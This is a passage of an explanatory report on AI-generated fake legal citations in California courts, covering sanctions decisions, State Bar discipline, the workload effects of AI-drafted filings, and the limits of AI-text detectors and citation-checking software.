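- A typing error usually changes a digit or two, but these citations were completely different from the real ones.
- The real cases didn't support his arguments. He had cited *Riddle v. Harmon* as an 1865 decision on the difference between a life estate and owning cash. The real case, from 1980, is about how to end a joint tenancy.
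- He couldn't have checked the citations before filing. If he had looked them up by volume and page, he would have found that the cases didn't exist. If he had looked them up by name, he would have found that they said something else.
- He admitted at the hearing that he had no vLex membership before the court asked for the copies.

He also admitted having AI "regenerate" the brief, hoping to organize it better. He had proposed a $500 fine, but the court imposed $1,750 and notified the State Bar.

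### A nonexistent case in a judge's order

The duty to catch a fabricated citation extends beyond the side that files it. *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos & Munoz*, decided on 5 March 2026, began as a dispute over a dog. Lawyers on both sides missed a citation to a nonexistent case, which ended up in a court order. The State Bar of California reproduces the decision in its course materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*

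The case, *Marriage of Twigg*, appeared in a Reddit article by a divorce and custody blogger, who called it a "watershed" decision of the California Supreme Court. A paralegal friend sent the article to Leslie Munoz, whose former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, wanted shared custody of the dog. Munoz cited *Twigg* in her declaration. Her cousin, a lawyer representing her for free, cited it in a letter to the other side, along with a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, which was also fake as cited.

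A San Diego court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, ruled for Munoz in September 2024 and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. Trial courts often have the parties draft orders. Torres's lawyer put both fake cases in the draft, even though they supported the ruling against her client, and the commissioner signed it. Anyone who had looked up the volume and page given for *Twigg* would have found a criminal case.

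Torres's side first pointed out the problem on appeal. Munoz's lawyer replied that the accusation was baseless and that the other side couldn't do basic research. She added two more citations for *Twigg* and an exact decision date, all fictitious. When the court ordered her to produce the case, she admitted that it didn't exist. At oral argument she said she couldn't remember where the extra details had come from and conceded that AI tools might have supplied them.

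The court fined her $5,000. It explained the amount by comparing her conduct with that of the lawyers in *Alvarez* and *Schlichter*. It considered hers significantly more serious because she had defended the fake case after a warning and still hadn't fully explained herself.

More broadly, the court held that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses her discretion, which would ordinarily be a reason to reverse the order. Torres still lost because he had forfeited the argument. His own lawyer had drafted the order, failed to check the citations and never objected to them. The court also couldn't consider his argument about how judges should decide who keeps a pet, because he hadn't provided a record of the hearing.

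In *Noland*, too, failing to notice fake citations hurt the opposing side. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award that side attorney's fees because its lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the citations. They seem to have learned of them only from the court's own order.

So a lawyer who doesn't look up the other side's cases can lose both a claim for fees and an argument on appeal. How this applies to people without lawyers is less clear. If the landlord's lawyer cited a fake case and the tenant failed to notice, a court might hold that the tenant had forfeited the point, since the rules on forfeiture aren't limited to lawyers. But the *Campos* court emphasized the duty of Torres's lawyer to verify an order she had written herself. A tenant who failed to spot a fake case in someone else's brief has a better excuse.

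The opinion also addressed judges, recommending that the Judicial Council or another suitable body consider rules or guidelines on verifying citations, especially in orders that the parties draft. Eight days later, more than eight months before the Stanford study, the court added a passage noting that the existing statewide provisions appear to cover only judges and staff who use AI themselves. The court considered it equally important for those who don't use AI to check the citations in proposed orders.

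### The Nevada County prosecutors

The most serious California case so far involves prosecutors, and it remains unresolved. In August 2025, lawyers for Kyle Kjoller filed a petition challenging his detention in Nevada County. The district attorney's response cited nonexistent cases and relied on an irrelevant provision of the state constitution, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, a page by Civil Rights Corps, the nonprofit that represents him. Government Technology reported that a judge had already noticed odd references that summer in a brief by another prosecutor in the office.

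Kjoller's lawyers asked the state appeals court to order the prosecutors to explain why they shouldn't be sanctioned. The court refused without giving reasons. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court sent the matter back and required the appeals court to issue that order, according to the appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the prosecutors deserved sanctions, but because it intervened, appeals courts may have trouble dismissing a well-supported complaint about fabricated citations.

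The district attorney at first admitted that AI had caused errors in one brief but denied that it had caused any in Kjoller's case, the ABA Journal reported. In February 2026, his office conceded that the errors bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. It acknowledged problems in four felony cases and said that an audit covering 18 months had found no others.

A former prosecutor who oversaw three of those cases described the office differently in a sworn declaration in August. CalMatters reports that she accused a supervisor of refusing to let her immediately tell the court about the mistakes and apologize. She said the office had encouraged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training. She also couldn't say for certain which errors were hers and which came from AI.

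Days later, the appeals court decided to use a referee to take evidence and make findings. CalMatters reported that the court had appointed a judge for this, while Civil Rights Corps says it announced that it intended to appoint one. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on sanctions. Kjoller's criminal case has ended in convictions on several felony firearms charges.

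The earlier decisions dealt with the lawyers who signed the papers. If the referee finds that the declaration is accurate, the court will have to consider how much blame belongs to the people who ran the office. The stakes are also higher than in a civil suit, because a judge who relied on a fake case cited by a prosecutor could keep someone in jail.

### A sanction of $999.99, and what it avoided

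In a 2026 case in Los Angeles Superior Court, the size of the sanction drew as much attention as the fake citations. A postal worker from Carson had sued her contractor, her insurer State Farm and others over failed repairs to her fire-damaged home. Her lawyers checked State Farm's motions, found cases and quotations that didn't exist, and raised them at a conference on 7 August.

The lawyer who drafted the motions confirmed seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. She had used an AI tool called Irys and wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations. The lead trial lawyer said he hadn't known about the AI use but accepted full responsibility for the filings.

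The judge ordered one of State Farm's lawyers to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that this is one cent below the amount that triggers notice to the State Bar under state law. A court must notify the State Bar of any sanction of $1,000 or more, except for discovery failures. Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom* explains that the lawyer must also report the sanction, even if the court makes no referral.

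The judge almost certainly chose deliberately to set the fine one cent below the threshold for reporting it to the State Bar. The judge may have thought that a public admission and a fine were enough, and that an investigation would be too harsh for a lawyer who had misunderstood her software. Section 128.7 gives that view some support, since it limits penalties to what deters. But the threshold exists so that the State Bar learns about misconduct and can see whether a lawyer repeats it in front of a different judge. Lowering the fine by a cent defeats that purpose and barely changes the penalty. The State Bar can still investigate, because anyone may file a complaint and newspapers covered the case.

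### Discipline by the State Bar

State Bar discipline can be far more serious for a lawyer than a court's fine because it can lead to suspension or disbarment. It also takes longer, since the State Bar first investigates and its own court then hears the charges or approves an agreed outcome.

Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* describes one lawyer's case in the State Bar Court. A federal judge in California's Eastern District had fined her $1,500 over citation errors in a wage-and-hour suit. She blamed human error and speculated that she might have miscopied handwritten notes. The State Bar Court counted her lack of candor with the federal judge against her, but it also counted her good character and 14 years of practice without discipline in her favor.

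Another lawyer facing charges over nonexistent, AI-drafted citations asked to enter the State Bar's alternative discipline program, which is meant for lawyers whose addiction or mental health problems contributed to their misconduct. The judge declined, saying that the lawyer had offered no grounds for a referral and that she wasn't sure there could be any, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. Her doubt makes sense if the lawyer simply didn't read what a chatbot wrote, because treatment wouldn't fix that.

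The State Bar can't discipline people who represent themselves, because they have no law license. When a tenant without a lawyer cites a fake case, the judge has to rely on fines, orders striking her papers or, in the worst cases, dismissal.

### Are the penalties consistent?

Every published decision holds the signer responsible for checking each citation. But the fines vary almost sevenfold among the five appellate decisions, and tenfold if the State Farm sanction is included.

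| Case | What the lawyer filed | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| *Noland* (2025) | 21 fabricated quotations in the opening brief, and more fake citations in the reply | $10,000 |
| *Shayan* (2025) | Fabricated quotations and misstated cases | $7,500 |
| *Campos* (2026) | Two nonexistent cases, then invented details to defend one of them | $5,000 |
| *Schlichter* (2025) | Four nonexistent cases | $1,750 |
| *Alvarez* (2025) | One nonexistent case and two misrepresented ones | $1,500 |
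| State Farm's lawyer (2026) | Seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings | $999.99 |

The number of fake cases accounts for little of the difference in fines. Where the count is known, the fine per nonexistent case was $2,500 in *Campos*, $1,500 in *Alvarez*, about $440 in *Schlichter* and about $143 for State Farm's lawyer.

Honesty explains only part of the difference in what the lawyers paid. The *Campos* court made a lawyer pay more for defending a fake case, and State Farm's lawyer, who admitted the mistake, paid the least. But the lawyer in *Alvarez* also admitted his mistake, and he paid only $250 less than the lawyer in *Schlichter*, whose account the court found not credible. The lawyer in *Noland* admitted relying on AI and paid the most, though his briefs contained far more fabrications and the court found the whole appeal frivolous.

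Some of the variation is reasonable because the statute and the rules give judges discretion. A standard scale seems to be forming in the Fourth District, one of the state's six appellate districts, which decided *Alvarez*, *Schlichter* and *Campos*. The later decisions there discuss the earlier ones, and the *Campos* court explained why it imposed a larger fine. It cited *Noland* repeatedly on lawyers' duties but didn't compare its fine with the $10,000 fine in that case.

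Federal judges in California are no more consistent in their sanctions. One fined the lawyer in the State Bar case $1,500, while the firm in *Lacey* paid about $31,000. The ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs firm fined for filing 'hallucinated' material in OnlyFans case* reports that another judge fined Hagens Berman and one of its partners $10,000 over four briefs in a suit involving OnlyFans's parent company, and fined a co-counsel who had used ChatGPT $3,000. The Daily Journal adds that the firm and partner had to file certifications with later briefs. A superior court judge could order something similar under section 128.7, which might do more good than a larger fine.

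It is harder to tell how judges treat lawyers compared with self-represented litigants. Damien Charlotin's database, which supplied the Stanford team with filings for its benchmark, had recorded more than 130 California cases by August 2026, according to CalMatters. Judges in the state had fined 19 people since *Noland*. That statewide number combines lawyers and self-represented litigants, so it doesn't show how either group has fared in Santa Clara or San Francisco.

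In principle, section 128.7 allows a judge to treat a law firm and a tenant differently. A $1,500 fine might only annoy the firm but equal a month's rent for the tenant. If the penalty can't exceed what is needed to deter, the tenant's should usually be much smaller, and a warning may be enough if she corrects the brief as soon as someone points out the problem.

### Do the penalties deter?

Whether a fine deters depends on its size and the chance of paying it. If a lawyer on a fixed fee would need five hours to check the 30 citations in a brief, and her time is worth $300 an hour, skipping the check saves her $1,500. If she cared only about money, a $10,000 fine would deter her if she thought the chance of paying it was above 15%. For a $1,750 fine, the chance would have to be above about 86%. A fine of $999.99 wouldn't deter her even if she were certain to pay it.

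Lawyers have more to lose than the fine, including clients, their reputation and possibly their license. This is one reason the threshold for notifying the State Bar matters. A lawyer who expects a fine of around $1,000 may fear the notice more than the fine.

The chance of getting caught citing a fake case is probably higher now than in 2024 and rising faster than the fines. After *Noland* and *Campos*, opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case cited in the filings they receive, and they found the problem in both *Shayan* and the State Farm case.

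But a penalty can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. The former Nevada County prosecutor said she hadn't known that a language model could insert nonexistent cases into a document it was editing. State Farm's lawyer thought her software had checked the citations. Her opponents exposed the errors almost 11 months after the *Noland* court published its opinion "as a warning". Lawyers like these need to learn how the tools fail, and they may learn that about as well from a well-publicized $1,500 fine as from a $10,000 one.

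The number of known cases worldwide has kept rising, from more than 1,200 in Charlotin's database in April 2026 to 1,922 by 18 August. More people are using AI to draft court papers, and more opponents are checking them, so the count could rise even if each user were becoming more careful. The increase therefore doesn't show that sanctions have failed. For example, if the number of AI-assisted briefs tripled while the number with fake citations doubled, the share with fake citations would fall by a third.

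A better test would be to check every citation in random samples of California briefs from before and after September 2025, whether or not anyone had complained about them. If the share of briefs with fake cases fell faster in California than in states without a decision like *Noland*, that would be reasonable evidence that the warning worked.

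## Do AI-drafted filings add to the courts' work?

AI-drafted filings probably add to the federal courts' work. People without lawyers have filed far more federal lawsuits since ChatGPT's release, and each case now generates more paperwork. It is too early to say whether the same is true in Santa Clara and San Francisco, because the latest official filing counts end on 30 June 2025 and the Stanford study's main figure comes from 2026 complaints.

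### How AI could add work or save it

AI can add to a court's work by bringing in cases that nobody would otherwise have filed. It can also lead the parties to file more or longer papers in each case. Each paper can take longer to check too, because a judge can't assume that a fluent brief cites real cases.

ChatGPT can add to a judge's work without adding a case. If the tenant with the broken heater would have sued anyway, but ChatGPT offers to write a motion and she accepts, the judge has one more motion to decide. When R. Rex Parris, the mayor of Lancaster, California, and a trial lawyer for nearly 40 years, used ChatGPT to answer a lawsuit, it offered to write discovery requests too and produced them within minutes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Those requests go to the other side rather than the court, but disputes over them often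 end in motions.

AI can also save the courts work. A clear complaint may spare the judge from ruling on a demurrer and reading an amended complaint. Clerks may get fewer badly formatted papers and fewer questions at the counter. A chatbot might even talk someone out of suing, for example by explaining that the deadline has passed.

Suppose a judge and her staff spend 60 minutes on a confusing handwritten complaint and 40 minutes on a clear typed one. If AI made every such complaint clear, the court would save time unless the number of complaints rose by half or more. But if checking each complaint took an extra 15 minutes, a rise of about 9% would cancel the saving.

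### Filings, judges and money in the two counties

The Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* gives each county's filings and judicial positions from July 2024 to June 2025. The council's *Trial Court Operational Metrics* (2026) adds data on funding and how quickly courts resolve cases.

| 2024–25 | San Francisco | Santa Clara |
|---|---|---|
| All civil filings | 18,389 | 31,459 |
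| Claims above $35,000 | 7,173 | 9,909 |
| Claims up to $35,000, except evictions | 6,214 | 14,740 |
| Evictions | 3,436 | 3,984 |
| Small claims | 1,566 | 2,826 |
| Positions for judges and commissioners, all case types | 55.9 | 82.0 |
| Claims above $35,000 resolved within a year | 48% | 61% |
| Funding under the state's workload formula | $65.3 million | $94.9 million |
| Funding as a share of estimated need | 118% | 97% |

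San Francisco's civil filings rose 19% in a year, from 15,430 in 2023–24. AI drafting was spreading at the same time, but other causes probably mattered more. Claims up to $35,000, excluding evictions, made up 58% of the increase. They rose 38% in San Francisco and 35% statewide, and debt collectors typically file many of them. Eviction filings rose 24% in San Francisco but fell 5% statewide, which suggests a local cause. Claims above $35,000 rose 8% in San Francisco, about the same as statewide.

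Santa Clara's figures in the table cover only one year, so they can't show whether filings rose. Even a large increase in lawsuits by people without lawyers might be hard to see in the total. If self-represented plaintiffs file about 8% of the county's complaints, as one reading of the Stanford rates suggests, doubling those complaints would raise the total by only about 8%.

Filings have also risen elsewhere for reasons that may have little to do with AI. A report by the analytics company Lex Machina, described by Legal Newsline, found that the superior courts in Los Angeles and Orange counties received more civil lawsuits in 2025 than in any year since 2016, partly because of debt collection. Nationally, civil filings in state courts grew from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators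 don't know whether AI contributed. She said contract cases were rising without an obvious economic cause, and that both debt collectors and people without lawyers could be using AI to write these filings.

San Francisco's court was already falling behind on larger claims. In 2024–25 it received 529 more of them than the year before but resolved only 25 more (5,086, up from 5,061). That year it took in about 2,100 more than it resolved.

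The court filled many of its clerical vacancies. The number of court clerks and senior legal process clerks rose from 117 in July 2024 to about 132 a year later. But the number of attorneys and law clerks, excluding supervisors, fell from 22.8 to 22 full-time equivalents. Clerical staff can process extra filings, but judges and the lawyers who assist them usually check the legal arguments.

The state's funding formula would be slow to reflect any extra work from AI. It multiplies each court's filings by the average number of minutes that staff spend on each type of case. For 2024–25, it used average filings from July 2020 to June 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed. More cases will eventually raise a court's estimated need, but longer papers and more checking will raise it only if the council measures staff time again and increases the minutes per case.

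A similar delay affects estimates of how many judges California needs. The council put the need at 1,968 judicial positions in 2024–25, slightly fewer than the 2,013 that existed. This suggests the state as a whole wasn't short of judicial positions by the council's standard, although some counties may have been. The estimate is of little use for judging the effects of AI since then.

### More federal cases, and more paper in each

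The strongest evidence that AI adds work comes from the federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy 2026, also circulated as *Pro Se Automation*) examined about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for roughly two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the year to September 2025.

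The number of these cases rose 79%, from an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490. To keep the total time they spent on these cases constant, judges would have had to spend 44% less time on each one. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, and the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly.

Shah and Levy measured activity within each case by counting docket entries, which record motions, responses, orders and scheduling. They had 46 million entries from 54 of the 94 federal district courts and looked at the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, entries per court in self-represented cases had risen 158%. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so about two-thirds of the growth came from additional cases and about a third from more entries per case.

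Entries per case also rose 23% in lawyers' cases, so self-represented litigants account for only part of the extra paper.

The study didn't find that cases took longer. About the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. Among the cases that ended within that time, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterward. But the number of dismissals roughly doubled, from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, and a judge has to read something before each one. Cases may have taken no longer because the courts had spare capacity. Judges may also have worked longer hours or given other cases less attention, which the data wouldn't show.

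Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so they couldn't compare courts with and without it. The pattern still fits the AI explanation well. Self-represented filings grew in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where writing the complaint is much of the work, but hardly grew in patent and securities cases. Self-represented filings also exceeded their previous peak in all but six states, which makes a local explanation unlikely.

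In Vermont's federal court, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100. The Decoder reports that nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking judges to order the government to process their stalled applications. Guides on Reddit recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and filing in Vermont because its court was fast. AI made the petitions easier to write, but people also learned from the guides that they could sue and where to file. The study's main findings hold when Vermont is excluded.

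### AI-style complaints fail more often

*The New Pro Se*, published in May 2026, found a similar rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs across about 2.8 million federal filings, from 11.3% to 16.9%. It then examined 12,842 of their complaints in civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases.

To measure AI drafting, the Stanford study scores each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths are, how often it uses words typical of AI writing and how varied its vocabulary is, then flags those with a high enough combined score. It doesn't use a commercial detector. Some complaints from before ChatGPT's release were also flagged, so the study counts only the increase since then. The flagged share rose 9.8 percentage points overall, 13.9 points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for chatbot-written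 text.

Among the freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones looked more professional. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others, so a careful reader had more to check. Of the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The study found no significant difference in how often the plaintiffs won.

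Shah and Levy found that overall dismissal rates barely changed, but AI-assisted cases could still be noticeably weaker. If about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

Early dismissals also limit the extra work. Among cases that had ended, 48% of the flagged ones and 39% of the others did so before the two sides had fully set out their positions. A judge may spend a few hours on such a case and never hold a trial. Many newer cases are still pending, though, and may turn out differently.

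### Why state courts may differ

Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts, which hear over 90% of the country's civil cases and generally have simpler rules. That is plausible, but the effect could also be smaller if suing in state court was already fairly easy without AI. For example, a tenant with a small claim could fill in a court form long before ChatGPT existed.

The federal growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, but in state courts many people without lawyers are defendants in debt and eviction cases. When such a defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff can usually get a default judgment with little work for a judge. If Claude helps the defendant write an answer, the case becomes contested. That may be fairer, but it would take more of the judge's time, even with no increase in the number of lawsuits.

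The same complaint can also create different amounts of work in federal and state court. Federal judges often screen self-represented plaintiffs' complaints themselves. In Santa Clara, a judge may not read the allegations until the defendant files a demurrer, so if the parties settle before then, a long complaint adds little to the court's work.

Federal results for California are also a poor guide to Santa Clara. *The New Pro Se* flagged 14.9% of recent freely written complaints in the Ninth Circuit, the federal region that includes California, one of the lowest rates in the country. The Stanford figure for self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara was 72%. The studies used different measures, years and types of case, so their rates can't be compared directly.

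### Judges report both better papers and more of them

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, spends much of her time reading papers by people without lawyers. Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, explains that many of these people can't afford a lawyer, while others have cases too weak or small to interest one. Braswell thinks AI-assisted papers can be easier to rule on. This makes sense if a chatbot turns ten pages of grievances into a list of claims, since the judge no longer has to work out what the plaintiff wants.

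Vera Scanlon, a chief magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" and more informed responses to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government. But she described a brief that seemed to make sense until she found it cited nonexistent cases.

Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, is much more worried. The Decoder reports that he called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". One of his cases allows a rough comparison of the same plaintiff with and without AI. Donald Sauve sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. The court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, he used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new complaint and 50 other filings. Staff had to read and catalog all of them, and Schiltz wrote a 14-page ruling dismissing the case again.

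AI made Sauve's papers neater but didn't fix the basic problem that he had sued in the wrong court. Braswell's experience is probably more typical of someone who has a valid claim but struggles to explain it. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, wrote that AI offers "great promise for enhancing access to justice" for people who can't afford a lawyer. That benefit may justify some extra work for the courts, even if AI never saves judges any time.

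All four are federal judges. Among state courts, Los Angeles County Superior Court has described the most strain. Its executive officer, David Slayton, told Law360 that filings had spiked over several years, that the court was short-staffed, and that its judges each handled nearly 900 cases a year. He didn't attribute the rise to AI.

### The cost of policing AI

No one has published an estimate of what AI-drafted filings cost California's courts. The closest official figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's January 2026 analysis of SB 574. The committee warned that the bill could lead to motions against lawyers for misusing AI, disputes over evidence and sanctions proceedings. It said the total cost was unknown but estimated that an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 in staff time, including the judge, clerk, bailiff and court reporter.

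At that rate, a half-hour hearing costs about $650. If SB 574 led to 500 extra half-hour hearings a year in Santa Clara, they would cost about $330,000, or roughly 0.35% of the court's $94.9 million in formula funding. The court could probably absorb that, although other litigants might wait longer for a hearing. Checking citations in a judge's office costs less than that rate because it doesn't require a bailiff or a court reporter.

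The committee analyzed the January version of the bill, before the Legislature made disclosure mandatory. Its estimate therefore leaves out disputes about whether a lawyer should have disclosed using AI. The committee also noted that the courts are "not funded on a workload basis". The Judicial Council uses a workload formula to divide money among the courts, but the Legislature doesn't automatically provide more when their work increases. In 2024–25, the courts received 92.8% of their estimated need under that formula.

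In May, Slomanson (2026) complained in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* that emerging rules push California's judges to check citations more aggressively with limited resources. He has a point, since the *Campos* decision on fake cases in judges' orders had come out two months earlier. But SB 574 is meant to put most of the checking on lawyers, who can do it before they file. If lawyers comply, judges should find fewer fake cases, though they will still have to check papers by people without lawyers.

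The complaint also applies to some courts more than others. San Francisco received 18% more funding than its estimated need but still resolved larger civil claims more slowly than most counties, so extra money alone may not be enough.

### Tools against excessive filing

California's vexatious litigant law is the main tool against people who sue too often. A judge can apply it to someone who has lost at least five lawsuits in seven years while representing themselves, not counting small claims. It also covers self-represented litigants who keep trying to reopen decided cases or who repeatedly file meritless papers in a single case.

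A defendant sued by such a person can ask the judge to make the plaintiff post security, which is money to cover the defendant's costs. The defendant must show that the plaintiff has no reasonable chance of winning. If the plaintiff doesn't pay, the judge dismisses the case. The judge can also issue a prefiling order, which requires the plaintiff to get a presiding judge's permission before starting another case without a lawyer.

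The law works better against a few persistent litigants than against a general rise in filings. In *The New Pro Se*, 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones. Someone suing for the first time wouldn't meet the law's test of five lost cases. A judge could still use the provision on meritless papers against a plaintiff who filed 50 of them in one lawsuit, but someone would first have to read enough to see that they were meritless.

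In ordinary civil litigation, a prefiling order restricts new lawsuits but doesn't stop further motions in a case that is already open. Each request for permission to file also takes a judge's time, and a chatbot can write those requests.

Schiltz went further in Sauve's case and ordered that any future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice". A California judge may not have the authority to issue the same order, because state law lets vexatious litigants ask for permission to sue. Shredding their filings unread would also discard any valid claims.

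Filing fees discourage some weak cases, but they may not deter many AI-drafted ones. The federal fee is $405, and California charges a comparable amount for larger claims. After ChatGPT's release, the number of self-represented federal plaintiffs grew while the share with a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%, so many of the new plaintiffs were evidently willing to pay. Higher fees would also keep out people with good claims and little money.

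California's rules generally limit the main written argument for or against a civil motion to 15 pages, but they set no page limit for complaints, and a litigant can still file many short motions. The page limits also apply to lawyers, while the vexatious litigant law generally doesn't cover lawsuits that lawyers file for their clients. Lawyers probably file most of Santa Clara's AI-drafted complaints.

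## Can courts screen filings for AI text and false citations?

Courts can use software to find many false citations, because a person can confirm each result by looking up the case. But they can't use it to prove that AI wrote a particular filing, since an AI detector gives only a score, and usually nothing in the court file shows whether the score is right.

Companies already sell courts tools that check for AI text and false citations. eCourtDate's vendor page, *AI Detection*, advertises a product that verifies cited authorities and ranks signs of machine-written text for a person to review. A California clerk must file a complaint that meets the format rules, so a flag from either check could only go to a judge.

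### What one flag is worth

Suppose a court receives 1,000 complaints, 350 of them drafted by AI, and uses a detector that catches 80% of the AI-drafted complaints and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The detector flags 280 complaints correctly and about 33 wrongly, so roughly one flag in ten is false. It misses 70 AI-drafted complaints.

A researcher who knew the detector's two error rates could calculate the true total of 350 from the 313 flags, as the Stanford team did with a more refined method, but she wouldn't know which 33 flags were false. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* likewise treats classifying one passage and measuring AI use across a large body of text as separate lines of research. A judge with one flagged complaint knows only the odds that the flag is correct, which are good enough to justify asking about the complaint but not to justify a penalty.

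The likelihood that a flag is false also depends on who wrote the complaints. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of human-written complaints by people who learned English as adults, and AI use among them was the same 35%, it would flag 280 of every 1,000 of their complaints correctly and 130 wrongly. Nearly a third of the flags would be false. Georgetown Law's warning about non-native English writers is based on 2023 research.

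### Detectors in late 2026

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2023. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026) tested general-purpose AI models and the commercial detector Pangram on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

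Those rates would nearly eliminate false flags in the example above, but they may not hold for complaints. The test documents were peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing, not court filings. Georgetown Law cites research from Dublin which concluded that a detector's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to its performance on other subjects. In the Stanford study, one detector's count of AI-written complaints depended heavily on its settings. The false-flag figure also combines all the English texts, so it doesn't show how often non-native writers were wrongly flagged.

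One of the paper's twelve authors works at Pangram Labs. This is probably not a serious conflict of interest, since the paper found that general-purpose models can match the company's product for less money. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

The Decoder reports that Pangram flagged one of 800 federal complaints from before 2023. With a sample that size, the true rate of false flags could be as high as about 0.7%, which would mean only four or five among the 650 human-written complaints in the example. But Pangram struggled with the Stanford team's filings with invented cases, so a detector that rarely flags human writing can still miss a lot of AI-drafted legal text.

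Text that a person wrote and AI then polished is harder to identify. On a smaller sample, the six leading commercial models that Desai and colleagues tested detected AI's involvement in 77% to 81% of such texts. The lightest set of edits changed a median of 2% of the words, and Pangram does not count editing that light as AI assistance. Many lawyers probably use AI to tidy up paragraphs they wrote themselves.

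People who want to avoid detection have a good chance of succeeding. In the 2023 experiment that Georgetown Law cites, paraphrasing almost completely defeated a detector. Newer detectors are still vulnerable. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, September 2026) reported that one evasion technique cut Pangram's detection rate from 77% to 24%.

General-purpose models can also explain their verdicts and quote the passages they relied on, which would help a judge more than a score alone. But the explanations can be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because it contained a date from before modern chatbots. When it made that argument about human drafts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy fell from about 80% to 35%. Complaints contain many old dates because they describe events before the lawsuit.

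### Could a detector enforce the disclosure duty?

A detector would be a poor way to find lawyers who break SB 574's disclosure rule, and it would get worse as more lawyers obeyed.

Suppose lawyers file 1,000 complaints in early 2027 and use AI in 350, as before. If 300 of those carry a disclosure, the court would need to screen the other 700, 50 of which used AI. The same detector would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag about 33 others, so 45% of its flags would be false. If 340 carried a disclosure, the detector would catch eight of the ten violations and still flag about 33 innocent lawyers, so about 80% of its flags would be false.

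The duty also covers uses of AI that leave little trace in the prose. If the San Jose lawyer only asks Claude for an outline and writes the complaint herself, the complaint contains no AI prose for a detector to find. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could tell who had come up with a text's ideas. When people had written stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Complaints may be harder than stories, because the law largely dictates their structure. An outline of a habitability claim (one over unlivable housing) would look much the same whether Claude or an experienced housing lawyer wrote it.

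Using a detector also raises a procedural problem, because California's Code of Judicial Ethics generally forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. Looking up a cited case is ordinary legal research, but running a complaint through a detector to find out who wrote it looks more like gathering evidence. A judge who did so would at least need to show the lawyer the result and let her respond. If the other side offered the score as evidence, it would have to show that the detector works on legal writing, which the Stanford results would make difficult.

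A judge who suspects undisclosed AI use can simply ask, which puts more pressure on a dishonest lawyer than a detector score would.

The same caution applies to Santa Clara's disclosure rule for ex parte material, which covers people without lawyers. A woman who asks for a restraining order in her second language could have her request wrongly flagged as AI-written. The judge would have little time to determine whether she had used AI, and the answer would not help establish whether she was in danger.

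### How software checks a citation

Checking a citation doesn't require knowing who wrote it. The software, or a person doing the same job, works through these steps:

1. It extracts each citation from the filing, along with the case name, any quotation and the legal point that the case is supposed to support.
2. It looks up the volume, law report and page number in a database of court opinions.
3. It compares the name of the case at that location with the name in the filing.
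4. It searches the opinion for the quotation and checks the page number given for it.
5. It compares the opinion with the legal point in the filing.

The second and third steps are simple matching, and they would have exposed the fake *Marriage of Twigg* citation in *Campos*. The fourth would have caught the made-up quotations in *Noland*. The fifth step takes judgment, because a court may discuss a rule without adopting it, or adopt it only for different facts.

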